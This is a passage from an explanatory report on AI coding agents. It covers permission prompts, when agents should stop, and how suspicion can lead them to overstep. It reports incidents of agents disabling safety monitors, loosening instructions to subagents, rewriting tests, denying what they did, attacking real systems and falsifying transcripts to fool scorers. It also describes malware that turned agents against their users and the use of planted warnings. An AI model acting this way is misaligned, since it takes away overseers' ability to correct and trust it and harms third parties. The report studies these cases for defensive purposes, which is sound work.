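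In surveys, many developers say they approve agents' requests without close review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was 61%, not significantly different from the rest.

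Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people review requests more carefully. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Wu and colleagues point out that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents. Training the bookkeeper to worry about malicious skills may therefore do little to improve how carefully the twentieth request of the day is reviewed.

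Sending users fewer approval requests isn't enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes did more than they had asked. Some participants reviewed every action, while others first set standing rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had mostly chosen "ask" as their rule, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

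The content of permission requests may matter as much as their frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request hadn't shown what the command would do. A request to run the payroll skill's "validation script" would have the same defect. A useful flag would show what the skill would send and where, and that the task doesn't require it. People use this kind of information, since 67.3% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

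Agents can also save people's attention by raising fewer alarms. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. With that limit set at 50 and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action for review let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of the actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan didn't measure real people, so the best rate for an actual firm could be quite different. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among dozens of dull ones.

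An agent can raise fewer alarms by inspecting closely only when something looks odd. In *Spider-Sense*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that stays alert while it works and starts a full security check only when it senses a risk. They report that this added 8.3% to running time and produced fewer false alarms than the defences they compared it with. The method depends on the agent noticing early signs of trouble, which the agents in earlier experiments seldom did. But a general instruction to be suspicious made models reject some correct search results.

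Hubs could also sort alarms once for everyone. At ten minutes each, one person could work through all 6,334 alarms from the survey in about six months, whereas separate agents would raise the same false alarms with every user who installed the skills. Older software catalogues already screen packages centrally. RubyGems, the public package index for the Ruby programming language, says in its *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025) that its own systems detect 70–80% of the packages it removes, which leaves some for users and their agents to catch.

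### Whether agents know when to stop

A threshold is useful only if agents can stop at the right moment and say that they have stopped. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing required tool or a contradiction between two records, and the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask about the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses or never refuses scores zero.

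The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini did 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back from 65.4% of those it shouldn't, while Claude did 76.5% and held back from 79.0%. Claude's pattern is therefore better where mistakes do more harm than delays, and Gemini's is better where delays do more harm.

On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. The table breaks down their behaviour on the tasks they should have declined.

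| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so, or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back, but neither refused nor asked | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

An agent that skips the payroll upload without mentioning it belongs in the second row. The case in the last row is rare but worse, because the bookkeeper would believe the salaries were safe. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

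Agents should be more cautious about irreversible actions, but in this test they weren't. The models effectively refused 63.0% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending money, and 62.0% of those that only asked for information. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent that reason. Agents that passed on wrong calculations without a warning had behaved similarly.

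Some agents also got around an obstacle by using another tool. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't use a verification tool that the task required, so it used another method. Setting a bad skill aside and using a sound method is a reasonable way to refuse a component, provided the agent tells the bookkeeper. Doing so silently hides that a required check was skipped. The replacement can also be more dangerous than the original. Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it.

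*AGENTABSTAIN* didn't include malicious skills among its reasons to stop, so its scores don't show how often an agent would refuse the payroll upload. Newer models have also replaced those it tested, though progress between generations was uneven. Claude and Gemini models became better at declining tasks, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at declining them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found almost no link between a model's success at a task and its success at declining the altered version, so a more capable agent won't necessarily be a better judge of when to stop.

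### Agents that refused malware

In August 2025, agents refused requests from real malware. An attacker had published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware stole passwords and keys directly, and also searched the victim's computer for three command-line agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it turned off the agent's permission checks and told it to list files likely to contain secrets or private settings.

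GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked passwords, found that the malware had targeted an agent on 366 computers, but only 95 of them produced the requested list. It concluded that many agents had refused, some explicitly because the request looked like a search for credentials.

Refusals explain only part of that gap. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the security company Wiz, found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini a smaller share. Other attempts failed because the agent had no credit left or was badly configured. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the program could by default read only its own working folder. Some of the missing lists were therefore due to limits on access rather than the models' judgment.

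The attacker changed the wording of the request several times. One version described the agent as an authorised penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its own systems, and Wiz found that this phrase led to more refusals. A real tester might use the same words, so some of these refusals would be false alarms in another setting. They would do little harm compared with helping a thief, because a tester can list files without an agent's help, while a thief's list could expose every password on the computer.

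The refusals did limited good, because the malware didn't need the agents for most of its theft. The attack leaked more than 2,000 working secrets, and the files that agents helped to find contained fewer than 100. Flags would have achieved even less, because the malware ran the agents in the background, where the user was unlikely to see a warning.

### Who may overrule a refusal

The bookkeeper can overrule the agent's doubts about the address, but the skill can't, even if SKILL.md claims that the user has already approved the upload.

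The firm may also have decided that nobody can send salaries outside, in which case the bookkeeper's approval isn't enough. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outside addresses. A user who still wants such an action has to leave that mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add its own prohibitions, which apply even when a member asks for an exception. These rules make a block slower to overrule, which is sensible for an upload that can't be undone but would be irritating for a minor action such as correcting spelling.

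The same mode returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. That keeps a mistaken classifier from stopping the work indefinitely, but it leaves the decision to a user who may not be paying close attention by then.

Overruling should also be specific. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. They also want users to be able to reject either one action or a whole approach. If the bookkeeper approves this month's upload, the agent should ask again when the address changes. If the bookkeeper forbids the upload because the salaries must stay inside the firm, the agent shouldn't email the file instead.

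## When suspicion leads an agent to overstep

The sixth premise in the case for auditing is that suspicion does not lead agents to exceed their authority. If the bookkeeper's agent decides that the payroll skill is malicious, it can skip the upload and tell the bookkeeper, but it may also be able to delete the skill's folder, disable a plugin for the whole team or attack the server that would have received the salary data. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how often suspicious agents take such steps. The nearest evidence comes from incidents in which agents exceeded their limits for other reasons. Those incidents are serious enough that a firm shouldn't assume the premise is true, though it can do a good deal to make it so.

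### Excessive agency and refusal

The usual definition of excessive agency comes from *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the non-profit OWASP's list of security risks for applications built on language models. The entry defines it as a weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. SC Media reports that excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

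OWASP traces the weakness to too much functionality, permission or autonomy, and illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but its plugin can also send them, so a hostile email can trick it into forwarding private messages to an attacker. The developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail (less functionality), log in with read-only access (less permission), or make the user press "send" on every message (less autonomy).

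The bookkeeper's agent can disable a plugin for the whole team only if somebody has given it an administrator's login, which summarising a payroll doesn't require. Using that login would be excessive agency even if the plugin were malicious.

Refusing the upload is different from disabling the plugin because the agent uses less power than it has. Without the administrator's login, the agent couldn't disable the plugin, but it could still refuse the upload.

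### Doing less and saying more

A reasonable rule is that suspicion can justify doing less than the task requires and telling principals more than they asked for, but doesn't give the agent any new powers. Principals can still grant those powers, as when a firm's security team tells an agent to remove every copy of a skill.

One reason to treat action and inaction differently is that an agent has to be right about more things to act. It needs only a plausible suspicion to skip the upload. To delete the skill for everyone, it should be right that the skill is malicious, that nobody depends on it, that deletion is the best response and that its principals would agree. If the agent is 90% sure of each, and the four are independent, the chance that all are true is about 66%. A mistaken deletion also affects colleagues who never asked the agent for anything, whereas the bookkeeper can reverse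 a mistaken refusal by telling the agent to go ahead.

"Doing less" should be measured against what would have happened if the agent had never started work. Without the agent, the alarm would have sounded and the folder would have stayed where it was, so silencing the alarm or deleting the folder is an action. Without this baseline, an agent could describe switching off an alarm as doing less because fewer messages go out. "Saying more" has limits too. An agent that emailed the payroll to an outside security researcher as evidence would cause the leak it was worried about. The bookkeeper needs to see the suspicious instruction and the address, and the agent can show both without sending the salaries anywhere.

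### Deleting a file that is also evidence

If the agent deletes the payroll skill, the firm may never learn where last month's salary data went. Investigators would want the upload address, the script's exact contents and the dates on the files. They could also use a copy to find which colleagues had installed the same skill. In the LiteLLM attack, Claude reported that it had deleted two stored copies of the malware, which no one had asked it to do. Little seems to have been lost, because the package index still offered the same file. If the index had already withdrawn it, those copies might have been valuable.

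Instead of deleting a suspect skill, the agent can stop using it, leave the folder alone and tell the bookkeeper that it is still installed. The risk is that a malicious file left in place may run again, perhaps through a hook that starts before the next session's agent has read anything. A firm that considers waiting for the bookkeeper too slow could authorise its agents to quarantine a skill, which means moving it to a place where no harness will load it. Quarantine preserves the evidence, and the bookkeeper can undo it if the skill turns out to be sound.

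### Disabling a component that turns out to be a monitor

A safety monitor can look a lot like spyware. It reads everything the agent does, sends reports elsewhere, and has nothing to do with the user's request. The agent usually can't inspect how it works, either. An agent checking for undeclared network traffic would have some reason to suspect the monitor. If the agent then disabled it, nobody would see that mistake or any later one.

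Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show that agents can disable a monitor even when they know it is one. In *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, Zorz (2026) describes both agents as doing ordinary engineering work, considering whether to keep the monitor, and talking themselves out of keeping it. Neither agent was doing a security audit, and neither seems to have thought the monitor was malicious.

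In one case, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' feedback on the chat service Slack, and told it not to post anything there while searching. The monitor later stalled. The agent at first decided that the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. Then the main agent changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed, and the subagent emptied the lists of people who receive them. The monitor kept recording, but nobody got an alert, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

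In the other case, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from existing code without changing the user's tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra weakened this instruction when it passed the job to a subagent, saying to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Both agents took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, Astra denied it.

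The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation.

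Whatever the cause, these agents read unrelated instructions as permission to weaken oversight. A general licence to disable suspicious components would make it easier for agents to conclude that they have such permission. The Astra case also shows that a written prohibition can weaken as agents pass work to one another. A barrier outside the agents would be more reliable, but the ones OpenAI had did not automatically stop either run. Zorz reports that OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer specifically to block attempts to disable monitoring, and that it plans to shut down any type of workload without an adequate case that its monitoring works.

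### Accusing a maintainer in public

An agent with access to the user's GitHub account can post a public warning that a skill is malware. If it did this for every skill the audit in the earlier example flags, it would make about 42 false accusations for each correct one.

An agent can also be right to raise an alarm but accuse the wrong person. An attacker may have taken over the maintainer's repository or, as with Paperclip, imitated its name, so the agent could be blaming the first victim. The accusation would also appear under the bookkeeper's name, possibly without the bookkeeper's knowledge.

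If the agent stays quiet, other people may keep installing the skill. The agent can reduce the delay by drafting a report with the evidence and asking the bookkeeper to send it to the hub. This fits OWASP's advice that an application that posts on social media for a user should get the user's approval. It is also roughly what happened with LiteLLM, where Claude found the malware and the engineer reported it.

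### Cutting off a theft in progress

The hardest case for the rule is an emergency. Suppose the agent sees a program copying the firm's payroll files to an unknown address at two in the morning. The bookkeeper is asleep and won't read a flag until the files are gone. The agent has an administrator's login and could disconnect the server. The firm would probably be grateful to a night guard who pulled out the network cable in the same situation. Following a rule to write a note and wait would seem to put procedure ahead of the people whose salary data is being exposed.

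The rule still lets the agent stop the program if the agent started it, since that only withdraws its own action. The agent can also stop supplying data and use any emergency contact the firm has given it. But it can't decide on its own to disconnect a server that other people use, change everyone's passwords or attack the machine receiving the files.

The firm can also set up emergency powers in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by a long-running model whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. The company paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. A firm could similarly let an agent cut its own sandbox's network connection or limit how much data can leave in an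 hour. OWASP recommends rate limits because they give people more time to notice a problem before it does much damage.

The comparison with the guard is also too favourable to the agent. A guard who has worked at the firm for years may know that its backup runs at two. An agent that has only seen this month's payroll could be unable to tell the backup from a theft. If a mistaken disconnection would cost $50,000 and the theft $20,000, then by the earlier cost threshold the agent should be at least 71% sure of a theft before disconnecting, even if it had permission.

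Plans will still miss some emergencies, and in some of those an agent would have prevented a real loss by breaking the rule. Those losses are probably worth accepting for now, because an emergency exception would rely on the agent to judge whether it was in an emergency. Incidents at Anthropic show how badly an agent can misjudge its situation.

### When agents trusted too much

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. The models therefore had good reason at first to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. They went wrong by continuing to believe this, or continuing to attack, as evidence against it accumulated.

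Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and one of them leaked a login that the model used to enter a security company's database. To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence that it was acting on a real system, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence that way following only about 1% of its actions.

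Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from 11% to about 88%. But the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. When an output included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated route.

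So these models were too trusting, but taking the evidence seriously would only have required them to stop and ask. The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 supports a similar point about authority. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. In replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

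Anthropic found that the models also tended to continue what they had begun. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An agent that had started to act against a supposedly malicious skill might be just as slow to notice evidence that the skill was sound. Anthropic didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to have the agent ask before it first acts against a tool, when a correction is most likely to work.

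Giving agents an explicit way to stop may help too. In one incident, an internal research model attacked unrelated systems nearby after the test environment automatically shut down its assigned target. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped. That was partly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Anthropic then changed the instructions to offer a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that option, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside parties after finding no way to abort its task.

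Newer models still overstep, but less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

### How attackers can exploit distrust

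Making agents more suspicious would give attackers something new to exploit. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent can write a false warning as easily as a false instruction. For example, an attacker might write on a web page that the firm's payroll checker is stealing data, and recommend deleting it and installing a "clean" replacement that is actually malware. OWASP lists compromised tools and compromised fellow agents as common triggers of excessive agency, so the warning could also come from a source the agent has worked with before.

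Attackers already use the language of security. In *MCPTox*, a poisoned description presented the theft of a private key as a security check, and the payroll skill's upload is supposedly for validation. A cautious agent could find such a step more persuasive than a careless one would, because it believes it should be checking things.

The weight an agent should give a warning about a tool depends on who could have written it. Let *w* be the chance that a malicious tool has a warning, and *v* the chance that a sound one does. A warning multiplies the odds that the tool is malicious by *w* ÷ *v*. Suppose 0.16% of tools are malicious and half of those have warnings. If only 1% of sound tools have warnings, a warning raises the probability that a tool is malicious to about 7.4%. If attackers plant enough false warnings that 10% of sound tools have one, a warning raises it to only 0.8%. Where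 attackers mainly warn people against sound tools, such as scanners that would catch them, a warning could be evidence in the tool's favour.

An agent should therefore check a warning through a source that the warning's author is unlikely to control, such as the hub's own security notices, and should tell the bookkeeper where the warning came from. It should be especially careful when the author recommends a particular replacement or asks it to send a file somewhere for analysis.

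The possibility of planted warnings is probably the best argument for allowing a suspicious agent only to stop and report. If it may also delete files, disable monitors and change settings, anyone who can plant a convincing warning can indirectly do those things too. Under the stricter rule, a false warning delays the work and confuses the bookkeeper. An attacker could still delay wages by casting doubt on the payroll skill on payday, or persuade the agent to skip a check that would have exposed a theft. The risk of skipped checks is another reason to run important ones in the harness.

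### Agents that edit their own harness

Coding agents now write parts of their own harnesses, so it is becoming harder to distinguish using a harness from changing it. Gertler and colleagues warn of "progressive envelope degradation". In their example, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. Each change alone may not look like a loss of control, but together they weaken the checks on the agent's work and increase what it can do.

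Suspicion could seem to justify each change. An agent that distrusts a scanner after several false alarms might exempt one folder from it. The agent might then give a replacement scanner wider access so it can check more files, and later remove the original because the two conflict. The Astra incident followed a similar course, although suspicion played no part in it. It began with a looser instruction, followed by a missing monitor and then a test that would fail if somebody put the monitor back.

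Investigating a harness can also turn into tampering with it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the software that scored their test worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, a check OpenAI hadn't switched on, and put great effort into falsifying the record.

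These agents weren't auditing anything for their principals, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But an agent auditing its harness would also investigate how the scorer works and what it records, so its early steps could look much the same. Permission to audit should therefore specify what the agent may read. The bookkeeper's agent needs to read the skill's folder but doesn't need to explore the firm's logging system.

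The choice of harness can greatly affect safety. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and instructions used in its products instead of those used in research tests. That result comes from a single evaluation, but it suggests that an agent might remove a lot of protection by editing its own controls.

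Gertler and colleagues propose recording the harness's configuration at the start and end of each run, along with every important change in between, so that gradual changes are visible. Each entry would give the old and new settings, who or what requested the change, who authorised it and whether anyone reversed it. The agent must not be able to rewrite this record. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, in which the recorded command wasn't the one that had run. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the record with separate observations of the system, since even a protected log can be wrong if it receives false information.

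A firm can apply the same rule to these edits as to other responses. An agent could tighten the limits on its own session without asking, for instance by giving up network access it doesn't need. It could propose other changes, such as removing a scanner it considers faulty, but someone with authority over the harness would have to make them.
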